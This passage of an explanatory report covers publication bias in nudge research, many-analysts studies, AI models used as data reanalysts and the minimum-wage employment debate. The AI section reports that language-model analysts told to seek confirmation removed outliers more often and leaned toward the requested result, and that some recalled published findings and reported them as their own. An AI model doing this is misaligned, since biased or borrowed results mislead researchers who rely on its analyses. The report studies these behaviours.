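| Trim and fill, which adds mirror images of extreme results | Szaszi and colleagues | 0.08 |
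| Average of adequately powered studies only | Szaszi and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Andrews–Kasy selection model | Szaszi and colleagues | −0.01 |
| Model averaging, all results | Maier and colleagues | 0.04 |
| Model averaging, most precise result per study | Maier and colleagues | 0.11 |

Every correction except the one that assumed moderate bias left an average of 0.11 or less, but the results conflict on whether any average effect remains. Maier and colleagues report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For all results together, it was 0.95 in favour of a zero average, or almost even. Someone who began with a 50% belief in a nonzero average would end at 51%. The same person would end at 76% using only the most precise results, and at about 3% using all the results for nudges that just provide information. "No evidence" in the paper's title therefore meant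 that the data were inconclusive about nudges as a whole, but many readers could easily take it to mean that nudges don't work.

### When nudges really do differ

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), who write the blog Data Colada, argued in *Meaningless Means #1* that the corrected and uncorrected averages were both meaningless. They looked up the most extreme studies in the meta-analysis. The largest food effect, 3.08 SD, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days and people ate more pasta on those days. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers who ran it, told them that it involved no nudging. The largest reminder effect, 1.18 SD, came from a trial of bedtime texts to teenagers. The trial had found no overall effect on sleep, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for its 20 non-Hispanic White participants.

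Maier and his co-authors answered in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that nudges vary and said that, with hindsight, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. But they defended averages because an average helps to judge a surprising result from a small study. For this type of nudge, their corrected average effect was 0.005 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.117 between nudges. The bedtime result has a standard error of roughly 0.5, so its weight should be about 0.117² / (0.117² + 0.5²), or 5%. That lowers the best estimate for the bedtime texts from 1.18 to about 0.07. This calculation is useful for an AI system that has found one striking study, provided the comparison group is sensible.

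The rejoinder also gives a corrected standard deviation of 0.32 for nudges as a whole, and estimates that 21.5% of them have effects above 0.3 SD. If effects are normally distributed around 0.04 with that standard deviation, about 45% of nudges would have the opposite of the intended effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to this implication. In the data, 91% of the estimates were positive, and the models assume that negative ones are scarce because researchers left them unpublished. The same pattern would appear if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some worked well, and the published estimates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

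The government trials offer a check because none of them are missing. At least three-quarters of their estimates were positive. The median was 0.5 percentage points, well below the average of 1.4, because a minority of nudges had much larger effects. These results support the lopsided pattern that Replication Index describes and make a 45% rate of backfiring hard to believe, but they also show that the typical nudge does very little. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 SD under the model-averaging approach and 0.44 SD under a selection model. Those averages cover only nudges that work, and an official choosing a nudge does not know beforehand whether it will be one of them.

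DellaVigna and Linos faced similar criticism because their academic sample also mixed very different nudges. Their *Response to "Meaningless Means #2"* called the criticisms "largely fair" and acknowledged some flaws in their data. Mertens and colleagues attributed the gap between their average and the one from government trials to their inclusion criteria. Only 7% of the studies in DellaVigna and Linos's analysis met those criteria, partly because the criteria excluded nudges that combined several techniques.

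### Publication bias across economics

Inflated effects are also common in other areas of empirical economics. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (2017), John Ioannidis, Tom Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos surveyed 159 areas, covering about 64,000 estimates from 6,700 studies. Median statistical power was 18% or less, close to the 17% in the example above. Using the adequately powered studies in each area as a benchmark, they found that nearly 80% of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and about a third by a factor of at least four.

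Bartoš and colleagues applied model averaging more widely in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology, and economics* (2024). In the median economics meta-analysis, the correction cut the probability that an effect existed from 99.9% to about 30%, and the median effect from 0.20 to 0.07 SD. In psychology, the probability fell from 99% to 56% and the effect from 0.37 to 0.26 SD. These results suggest that large reductions are normal, but they share the nudge reanalysis's assumptions, including its difficulty with lopsided effects, so 30% is too precise a starting probability for an economics claim.

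The right discount also depends on the research design. In *Methods matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes analysed test statistics in economics journals. They found more signs of *p*-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it reaches significance, in studies that rely on instrumental variables, which use some outside source of variation to imitate an experiment. They found fewer signs in randomised trials and in studies that compare people just above and below an eligibility cutoff. The five most prestigious journals were no better than others, and the problem did not lessen over time.

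But randomised trials can still be published selectively. When DellaVigna and Linos reexamined the 2020 data and kept only the strongest result from each paper, they found ten papers just above the significance threshold and two just below it. The evidence of selective publication was weaker for experiments alone because there were few of them. More recently, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues adjusted for publication bias and reached the conclusion in the title of their 2026 paper, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

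### What a model would learn from abstracts alone

If a language model learned about nudges only from abstracts, almost all of its examples would be successes. Of the 26 academic trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected, only three had no significant result on the main outcome, and two of those three emphasised a significant result for a subgroup or a different outcome. The model could therefore count 25 successes and estimate a 96% success rate.

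Adjusting for the estimated publication filter gives a very different share of trials with significant results. If a nonsignificant trial is a tenth as likely to be published as a significant one, the three published nonsignificant trials represent about 30 that researchers ran, and the 23 significant trials are 43% of the total. The raw counts around the significance threshold suggest a weaker filter, with nonsignificant trials two-ninths as likely to be published, which would raise the share to about 63%.

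The abstract of the meta-analysis would reinforce the mistake, since it reports a substantial average effect and mentions only a "moderate" bias. If the model then gave more weight to the title of the reanalysis, it might instead conclude that nudges do nothing. Human experts seem to have picked up some of the same optimism from the literature. DellaVigna and Linos asked 66 academic researchers to predict the average effect in the government trials, and their median answer was 4.0 points. The median among 28 people who worked in nudge teams was 1.95, much closer to the true figure of 1.4.

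Based on the government trials, a city that plans to send a redesigned reminder letter has about a 75% chance of raising take-up at all, and about a 25% chance of raising it by more than 1.4 points. The 8.7 points reported in the journals would be a very poor forecast. Even so, raising take-up by 1.4 points among 100,000 residents would bring in 1,400 more people at almost no extra cost, so an AI system that told the city not to bother could also be giving bad advice.

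## How much results depend on who analyses the data

Three teams analysed the same collection of nudge studies, and their estimates of the average effect ranged from −0.01 to 0.43 SD. They disagreed mostly about how to handle missing studies, but analysts can also reach different answers when nothing is missing. Researchers measure this disagreement with many-analysts studies, in which independent teams use the same data to answer the same question. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this disagreement, because it only shows how much an estimate would vary if the same team repeated the same analysis on new samples.

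### Immigration and support for social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test a long-standing idea in political economy, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The 161 researchers used an international survey about whether governments should provide benefits such as pensions, health care and help for the unemployed. It covered 31 countries in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Each team designed its own statistical models and submitted a plan before running them. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so the teams had little reason to hunt for a striking result.

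Seventy-one teams produced numerical results, from 1,253 models. Just over half of the estimates showed no significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration significantly reduced support for social policy, and 17% showed that it significantly increased support. The teams' own conclusions also conflicted. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants in a country and for the change in that number, which gave 89 conclusions. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. If only one of these teams had published, a reader would have had about a one in four chance of reading that immigration erodes support for social policy.

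Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread using 107 features of the models and teams, such as the choice of survey question, the type of regression and the researchers' expertise. Features of the research design explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Of the variation between teams, 82% remained unexplained. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs about immigration predicted what a team found.

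The same code always gives the same answer, so the unexplained variation isn't random. With only 87 team-level cases, the researchers could not test all 107 features at once, and choices may matter mainly in combination. They also simulated 2,304 models that differed only in 23 decisions, but a regression on those decisions explained only 16% of the variation in results. So an AI system probably can't tell from a paper's methods section how far the result is from what other teams would have found.

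### One question in three stages

A vague question might explain much of this disagreement. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Pörtner, 2025) tested this by having 146 teams do the same task three times under increasingly strict rules. The teams used data from a large government survey, covering 2006 to 2016, to estimate how much DACA changed the probability that eligible people worked full-time. DACA is a US programme that gave some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation and permission to work.

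In the free-choice stage, the organisers set only the question and the data source. In the shared-design stage, they also defined an eligible group and a comparison group, and told the teams to compare how full-time work changed in each after DACA began. In the cleaned-data stage, they kept that design and gave the teams a finished data file with both groups marked.

The table shows results in percentage points. Precise estimates get more weight in the effects, and the interquartile range is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates.

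| Stage | Median effect | Middle half | Interquartile range | Median standard error | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 2.6 | 1.2 to 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 78% |
| Shared design | 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Cleaned data | 5.1 | 3.6 to 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 64% |

Giving every team the same research design made the spread of estimates slightly wider, mainly because many teams did not follow the instructions exactly. The eligible group had to meet several conditions, including age at arrival, citizenship, and either a high school diploma or military service. No more than a third of the teams matched the definition fully. Some included people who arrived at 16, although the limit was under 16. A few selected people who had not served in the military, apparently because they misread a survey code. Teams that matched the definition tended to get larger effects,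 like those that most teams found later with the cleaned data. Many of the others got results close to those from when teams chose their own designs. The estimates therefore split into two clusters, which widened the middle of the distribution.

Smaller samples probably contributed too. The median sample fell from about 180,000 people to 25,000, and the median standard error doubled. In a smaller sample, including or leaving out a few hundred people changes the result more.

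The spread was narrowest once everyone had the same cleaned file, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from preparing the data, a step readers and reviewers rarely see. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because none of the planned tests found a significant change in the variance of the effects between stages. Extreme results also occurred under every rule, and even with the cleaned data, individual estimates ranged from −81 to +65 points.

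The choice of regression method, survey weights and standard error adjustment explained 16% of the variation in effects in the free-choice stage, 7% in the shared-design stage and 2% in the cleaned-data stage. The 435 submissions adjusted for 333 different sets of characteristics, though for this research question the choice of set made little difference. Teams that found large effects in one stage did not consistently find them in the others. A team's free-choice estimate had a correlation of only 0.20 with its shared-design estimate and 0.02 with its cleaned-data estimate. Randomly assigned peer review between the stages had no consistent effect.

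The median effect also roughly doubled, from 2.6 points in the free-choice stage to 5.1 in the cleaned-data stage. If the organisers had chosen a different comparison group, the teams might have agreed just as closely on another number. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner warn that setting standards without testing them could make results agree more closely on a wrong answer.

### A random sample of published claims

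Organisers of many-analysts studies may pick questions on which they expect experts to disagree. The SCORE reanalysis study mentioned earlier, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five analysts received one claim, the original data and the paper. Each chose an analysis and reported a single main result. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

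Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 SD of the published effect, and 57% fell within 0.20 SD. The narrower limit is strict. The standard error in a trial of 400 people is about 0.10 SD, so a reanalysis could differ from the published effect by 0.05 SD without changing what anyone should believe. The conclusions agreed more often than the estimates. In 74% of the reanalyses, the conclusion was the same as in the original study, in 24% the result was null or inconclusive, and in 2% the effect was in the opposite direction.

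Some claims were much more robust than others. More than half of the analysts supported the original claim in 80% of cases, and all five supported it in 34%. If every reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of supporting the claim, all five would agree with it in only about 22% of cases (0.74⁵). Robustness therefore depends partly on the claim itself, and a forecaster who could recognise fragile claims in advance would gain resolution.

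For experiments, 44% of the new estimates were within 0.05 SD of the published effect, compared with 28% for observational studies. This makes sense because random assignment removes many decisions about whom to compare and what to adjust for. Larger samples did not bring the new estimates closer to the published effect. Extra data reduces sampling error, but analysts still have to choose a model.

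The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median effect of 0.35 SD, compared with 0.43 SD in the original papers. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave small effects. In the economics and political science project described earlier, the median reanalysis estimate was 99% of the published effect. The projects may differ because those teams mostly varied the original analysis, whereas Aczel and colleagues' analysts were free to design their own.

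The literature as a whole may be less robust than this sample. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose published results they could not reproduce. The analysts had also seen the original paper, which could have led them to make similar choices.

### Adding analyst variance to sampling error

Suppose that an AI system finds one paper reporting that a programme raised employment by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0. The usual 95% interval is about 3 ± 2.0. Suppose also that other competent teams would get different answers from the same data, with an interquartile range of 3.1 points, as in the free-choice stage of the DACA study. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between analysts is about 2.3. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

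$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{analyst}}^2} = \sqrt{1.0^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 2.5$$

The 95% interval widens to 3 ± 4.9, or from −1.9 to 7.9 points. With no other evidence, the probability that the programme raised employment falls from 99.9% to about 88%.

This addition is legitimate when the reader has one team's estimate, and that team could just as well have been any other competent team trying to measure the same quantity. The teams' estimates must also centre on the right answer. Published papers often break these conditions. If a paper reports the most favourable of several analyses, its estimate is too high, and a wider interval will still be centred on the wrong value. If two groups of researchers defend rival designs, as in the dispute over minimum wages, it is better to assign a probability to each design than to treat their disagreement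 as random noise.

The calculation can also count some sampling error twice, because part of the gap between teams' estimates is sampling error when they keep different people in their samples. In the extreme case, the spread of 2.3 already includes all the sampling error, and the interval should be ±4.5 instead of ±4.9. The difference is small here, but it would matter if the analysts' spread were close to the standard error. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner caution against comparing the spread directly with the standard error, because a rule that shrinks the sample raises the standard error even if the analysts disagree as much as before.

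Combining the study's interquartile range and median standard error for each stage gives an interval of about ±4.7 points for the free-choice stage and ±5.0 for the cleaned-data stage. The analysts agreed more by the end, but the smaller sample added about as much uncertainty as the agreement removed.

A reader who has the average of all the teams' estimates should not add the full analyst variance. If 145 teams made independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.3, the standard error of their average would be about 0.2, and the interval would return to about ±2.0. Averaging would not remove a mistake that most of the teams shared.

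A normal curve also understates how often extreme estimates occur. The unweighted standard deviation of the free-choice estimates was 9.5 points, four times what the middle half of the estimates would imply, because a few teams reported enormous effects. An AI system should therefore allow for some chance that a single paper is completely wrong.

The spread of 2.3 points comes from one observational question and may differ for others. In the invented mentoring trial, the standard error was 0.10 SD. If other reasonable analyses of that trial varied by 0.05 SD, the interval would widen only from ±0.20 to ±0.22. Analyst variance matters most for large observational studies, where standard errors are small and analysts have many choices to make.

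### Whether the teams answered the same question

The main criticism of this research is that analysts may get different results because they interpret the research question differently. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed an influential study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Auspurg and Brüderl argue that the main cause was an unclear research question. One team might compare all dark-skinned and light-skinned players, while another compares only players in the same position and league. Both results could be correct, because the teams are estimating different quantities.

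Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar objection to the immigration study. The teams could choose among six areas of social policy and several measures of immigration, so in Engzell's view they tested several hypotheses. Immigration might, for example, reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions. This is a fair objection to treating the 1,253 models as answers to one question. But the features Breznau and colleagues recorded included the choice of survey question and immigration measure, and together these features still left most of the variation unexplained.

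Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the variability in these projects to three avoidable pitfalls in how people analyse data. In later guidelines, LMU Munich reports, Auspurg and Brüderl ask organisers to define which uncertainty they want to study, follow established research procedures, and summarise the results with proper meta-analysis. The summary method makes some difference. When Huntington-Klein and Pörtner followed the pair's earlier suggestion to give precise estimates more weight, the interquartile range of the free-choice estimates fell from 3.7 to 3.1 points.

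The DACA study supports both sides. A clearer question did not bring the teams' results closer together, though their failure to follow the definition fits the complaint about poor choices. But even with cleaned data, which removed most chances for such errors, the teams' estimates still had an interquartile range of 2.4 points.

Aczel and colleagues checked quality more directly by asking other experts to rate a subset of the reanalyses. The highly rated analyses matched the original conclusions less often than those with medium ratings, whereas they should have matched most often if weak work were causing the disagreement. The gap may be noise, and matching the original paper does not make an analysis right. The analysts' own ratings of their expertise also made no visible difference, though most rated themselves highly. So removing the weaker analysts probably would not have produced agreement.

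How much an AI system should allow for differences between analysts depends on what it can check. If a paper states exactly what it is estimating and shares the code that prepared the data, the system can rule out some misunderstandings and errors. For a question like the DACA one, it might then use the spread from the cleaned-data stage, about 1.8 points, instead of 2.3. If it has only an abstract, it should use the larger figure, since published papers can also contain coding errors and answer slightly different questions.

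### AI systems as analysts

Many-analysts studies take months or years to organise, so researchers have begun to use AI systems as the analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave three datasets to four language models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team. The datasets were the referee data, data from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running US election survey. The researchers specified the estimand in advance, which answers much of Auspurg and Brüderl's objection. Each system cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, wrote the code and decided whether the hypothesis held.

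Another AI system checked the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them. The estimates and conclusions still varied widely among the runs that passed. The conclusions also depended on which model did the analysis and how sceptical it was told to be. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical prompt and the most confirmation-seeking one by 34 percentage points on the election survey and by up to 66 points on the programming trial. In the programming trial, systems told to seek confirmation removed outliers more often. In the referee data, systems told to be sceptical more often adjusted their standard errors for repeated observations of the same player.

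The most extreme prompt openly encouraged *p*-hacking, so these gaps show what a determined user could get. Ordinary changes of wording probably matter less. The automatic check rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking prompts, but those that passed still leaned towards the requested answer. A user could generate 50 defensible analyses in an afternoon and publish the most favourable one.

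In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had AI models reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE. Their main model, Claude Opus 4.7, received a claim, the paper and the data, and analysed each study five times. It produced usable estimates for 169 studies. The conclusion that most of its analyses reached matched the original in 80% of the studies, and its average effect was within 0.05 SD of the original in 24%. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, matched the conclusion in 81% and 83%, and came within 0.05 SD in 34% and 31%. For some studies, the original data were unavailable and the models used data from a replication, which lowered the agreement.

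Aczel and colleagues' human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the studies with usable estimates. For those 82, the AI conclusions matched the original in 95% of cases, compared with 83% for the humans. The AI system may have matched more often because it stayed closer to the paper rather than because it analysed the data better. Its effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. The 0.11 correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.32, and most of the human averages are based on about five results each.

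Prompts had less influence in Holtdirk and colleagues' study than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Asking for a supportive or a critical review changed the share of effects within 0.05 SD of the published effect by only four percentage points. The two findings are compatible because Holtdirk and colleagues used milder prompts and measured closeness to the published effect rather than support for the hypothesis. Removing the methods section made no difference, and giving the model only the abstract lowered the share from 24% to 22%. The model seems to have relied more on the claim and the dataset's structure than on the paper's description of its methods.

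A harder task is to test a claim on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 39 SCORE replications, 20 of which had met their criteria for success. An AI agent had to extract the claim, search for suitable data, plan and run the analysis, and interpret the result. The researchers scored 3,128 steps as well as the final verdicts. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%. With so few claims, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 62 to 87%. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched the human team 51% of the time.

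The agents were much better at running code than at finding data. When GPT-5 searched for the datasets behind 19 observational replications, it found at least one suitable source in 63% of cases and everything it needed in 16%. The benchmark then supplied the data for the analysis. GPT-5's verdicts also matched the human ones less often when it wrote its own code instead of starting from the human team's. Newer models may do better, but the scores show that code can run without errors and still lead to the wrong verdict.

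ReplicatorBench does not cover analytical robustness. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the team is developing a separate benchmark for it.

### Whether a model could measure robustness by itself

An AI system with access to a study's data could analyse it 100 times and report how much the results vary. At the $5 cap per run that Holtdirk and colleagues set, this would cost at most $500. They found that the range of AI estimates for a study generally followed a similar pattern to the range of human estimates. If that holds up, an AI system could use the range of its estimates to distinguish fragile claims from robust ones, even if the range didn't accurately measure how fragile they were.

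Runs of one model are not independent, because they share training data, habits and misunderstandings. If a model misreads a survey code, it may do so in all 100 runs, which will then produce nearly the same wrong number. Memory of the literature can have the same effect. In the referee task, some of Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts recalled the published findings and reported those.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two runs, so that ρ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when every run makes the same mistake. If the errors of individual runs have variance σ², then the expected variance among the runs, and the number of independent analyses that *m* runs are worth when averaged, are:

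$$\sigma_{\text{visible}}^2 = \sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies these formulas to 100 runs, with a true analyst standard deviation of 2.3 points and a sampling error of 1.0. The last column gives the 95% interval that the system would put around one analysis if it trusted the spread it could see.

| Correlation between runs | Visible standard deviation | Independent analyses | Reported interval |
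|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 100 | ±4.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 | ±4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | ±3.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | ±2.8 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the interval should still be ±4.9, but the system would report ±2.8. If it averaged the 100 runs and treated them as independent, it would do even worse, estimating the analyst error in the average at about 0.1 points when the real figure is about 2.1. Running the model 1,000 times would not help, because the shared error would stay the same.

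Using several models and varied neutral prompts should make errors less correlated across runs, although models trained on similar text will still share some mistakes. The system should choose the estimand before it starts and report every run, so that neither it nor the user can select a preferred result. It should also use human results to correct its verdicts, because the AI verdicts in Holtdirk and colleagues' comparison supported the original claims more often than the human verdicts did. If humans and AI systems had both reanalysed enough studies, researchers could calculate how often human analysts agree when all of a model's runs agree, and the system could report that percentage.

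Agreement between a model's runs should usually raise confidence only a little, because all the runs use the same original data and a chance result in that data can affect every one of them. Suppose a published claim starts with the 60% probability of being true suggested by the SCORE replications. Suppose also, for illustration, that all of a model's runs would support the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. The probability then rises to 66% if all the runs support the claim and falls to 33% if they don't.

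## The dispute over minimum wages and jobs

The teams in the many-analysts studies had little reason to prefer one answer. Research on minimum wages is more divided, and some economists have defended the same side for decades. David Neumark of the University of California, Irvine, and his co-authors usually find that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Arindrajit Dube of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his co-authors usually find little or no effect. Part of the disagreement disappears when the question is stated exactly. The rest depends on choices about data and comparisons, which the two sides disputed again in 2026.

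Economic theory doesn't settle whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment. In the basic model of supply and demand, employers who must pay more hire fewer people. But many employers have some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony. They can pay less than their competitors if they accept more vacancies and resignations. A legal minimum makes those jobs easier to fill, so employment can rise, at least until workers cost more than they bring in.

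### Two measures of the same effect

Economists usually report the employment elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. The own-wage elasticity instead divides the change in employment by the change in the group's average pay:

$$\varepsilon_E = \frac{\%\,\Delta\,\text{employment}}{\%\,\Delta\,\text{minimum wage}} \qquad\qquad \text{own-wage elasticity} = \frac{\%\,\Delta\,\text{employment}}{\%\,\Delta\,\text{average pay}} = \frac{\varepsilon_E}{\varepsilon_W}$$

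Here ε_W is the percentage change in the group's average pay for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which one study finds an employment elasticity of −0.10 for restaurants and another finds −0.02 for shops. A 10% rise in the minimum wage would cut restaurant jobs by 1% and shop jobs by 0.2%, which makes restaurants look five times as sensitive. But if the rise lifts average pay by 5% in restaurants and by 1% in shops, where fewer people earn the minimum, the own-wage elasticity is −0.20 in both.

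An own-wage elasticity of −0.20 means that job losses cancel about a fifth of the group's potential gain in total earnings. At −1, they cancel all of it. Dube and Zipperer call an effect small if the elasticity is above −0.4, medium between −0.4 and −0.8, and large below −0.8, though they admit these cutoffs are partly subjective.

The same job losses can look minor next to the rise in the minimum wage but serious next to the rise in average pay. In one of Neumark's recent estimates, a 10% rise in the minimum wage cut restaurant employment by about 1.4% and raised average restaurant pay by about 1.6%. The own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in average pay, was therefore −0.86, and the job losses cancelled most of the gain in pay.

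Whether an employment effect is large or small also depends on the group studied. An employment elasticity of −0.05 would be a small effect for the teenagers in Dube and Zipperer's example, about 40% of whom earn the minimum wage, but a large one for college graduates, few of whom do. Teenagers can also lose jobs to adults, and a study of teenagers would then find a loss even if the total number of jobs stayed the same.

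The size of the rise may matter as well, but the evidence on large rises conflicts. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2026) covers 2011 to 2019 and finds that relatively large rises cut the working week of people with little education and experience by just under an hour, while smaller ones had no detectable effect. A count of jobs would not show that loss. But *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (2023) reports that fast-food employment increased after the minimum wage nearly doubled, with an own-wage elasticity of +0.69.

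### How each side counts the studies

Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected 70 US papers published since 1992. For 57 of them, they asked the researchers which estimates best captured their conclusions, and they received replies for 48. Of the preferred employment elasticities, 79% were negative and 46% were negative and significant at the 5% level. The shares were lower for low-wage industries, at 65% and 32%.

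Noahpinion's *The minimum wage pushback*, a 2021 blog post, objects that researchers may prefer their significant results and that Neumark and Shirley made their own choices where nobody replied. The second problem was probably minor, because when Neumark and Shirley compared their initial choices with the replies they received, the differences were roughly symmetrical.

Dube and Zipperer's 2024 collection of own-wage elasticities takes one figure from each of 88 studies in the United States, Canada and Europe. The median among the 72 published studies was −0.13. It was −0.17 for studies of teenagers and 0.02 for the 21 studies that covered low-paid workers broadly. About 71% of the published estimates were above −0.4, and 17% were below −0.8. The latest version of the *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer, 2025) has grown to 97 studies, 78 of them published, but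 its documentation doesn't give an updated median.

The two reviews contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Dube and Zipperer compared the published US studies in their review with those in Neumark and Shirley's. Both reviews included 36 of the same studies and recorded the same direction of effect for 33 of them. The median own-wage elasticity across all 36 was −0.20, so most of the effects were negative but the typical one was small.

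The reviews differ mainly in which studies they include. Dube and Zipperer left out 33 of Neumark and Shirley's studies, nearly always because the studies had no usable estimate of the effect on pay. Only 15% of those 33 found a positive effect on employment. Neumark and Shirley's collection lacked 20 of Dube and Zipperer's studies, many of them too recent, and half of the 20 found a positive effect. Dube and Zipperer have a good reason to require a significant rise in pay, since a minimum wage that changed nobody's pay is unlikely to have reduced employment. But this requirement also favours studies that overestimate the rise in pay, which pulls the own-wage elasticity towards zero because the rise in pay is its denominator.

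Neither review corrects for publication bias. Card and Krueger tested for it in 1995 and found that later studies had more data but no larger estimates relative to their standard errors, although a real effect should have made them larger. This suggested that researchers or journals were selecting significant results. Doucouliagos and Stanley tested for publication bias again in 2009. According to Noahpinion, their paper found that the estimates were skewed towards job losses, and that correcting for this greatly reduced the average loss. The blog's own guess is an employment elasticity of about −0.05.

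These tests are a reason to discount the older negative results, but they don't show the direction of the bias now. Dube and Zipperer also doubt that precise estimates are more accurate, because a more careful comparison often uses less of the data. If they are right, a correction that relies on precision could mislead. In their collection, the median own-wage elasticity was −0.45 for studies from the 2000s and 0.00 for those from the 2020s. They suggest giving more weight to recent studies because methods have improved.

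### The 2026 exchange

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, accept the newer methods but argue that other choices produced the reassuring results. They mainly criticize a 2019 paper by Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer, which studied 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016. Cengiz and colleagues compared each state with states that had not changed their minimum wage, from three years before the increase to five years after. They counted jobs that paid between $4 below and $5 above the new minimum. The number of jobs paying below it fell by about 1.7% of total employment, and the number paying just above it rose by almost the same amount. They concluded that employers had raised pay without cutting jobs.

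Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez repeated the analysis with other choices. They also re-estimated a 2024 analysis by Dube and Lindner, which used 60 minimum wage increases. The table shows the average change in employment after an increase, with 95% margins of error. The average minimum wage increase in the 2019 paper's data was about 10%.

| Jobs and increases | Employment measure | Larger states count more | States count equally |
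|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs, 2019 paper's increases | Per current resident | −0.13% (±0.76) | +0.11% (±0.61) |
| All jobs, 2019 paper's increases | Per resident, population held fixed | −0.61% (±0.54) | −1.32% (±0.74) |
| Restaurants, 2019 paper's increases | Per current resident | −0.93% (±0.85) | −0.93% (±0.57) |
| Restaurants, 2024 analysis's increases | Per current resident | −0.09% (±0.94) | −1.00% (±0.85) |
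| Restaurants, 2024 analysis without California and New York | Per current resident | −1.05% (±0.65) | −1.27% (±0.82) |

Dividing jobs by population makes the most difference in studies of total employment. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 residents and 600,000 jobs, and then loses 1% of both. It has 6,000 fewer jobs but still 60 for every 100 residents, so an analysis of jobs per resident would show no effect. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found that population fell by 0.8% after a minimum wage increase when they weighted states equally. When they gave larger states more weight, the fall was only 0.2% and was not statistically significant.

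Those lost jobs should count against the minimum wage if low-paid workers moved away because they couldn't find work, but not if families left because housing was expensive. In an interview that Paul Krugman published as *Arindrajit Dube on Wages* (2026), Dube replied to the population argument without naming the paper, calling it "silly". He said that the states that raised their minimum wages have been falling behind other states in total jobs for 45 years, largely because college graduates have moved to the Sunbelt.

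The spread of job losses across wage levels gives some support to that reply. When states are weighted equally and population is held fixed, nearly two-thirds of the 1.32% loss is in jobs paying more than $5 above the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez attribute this to business closures, which eliminate well-paid and low-paid jobs together. Dube and Lindner treat losses so far up the pay scale as a sign that employment in the states was already following different trends.

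The size of the loss also favours Dube's explanation. In the same analysis, the number of jobs below the new minimum fell by about 1.5% of total employment. A net loss of 1.32% is about what would result if nearly all of those jobs had disappeared instead of moving to higher pay. Restaurants make up about 7% of employment, so their losses account for only about a tenth of a percentage point, and closures seem unlikely to explain most of the rest. The estimate of −0.61%, which gives larger states more weight, is easier to believe.

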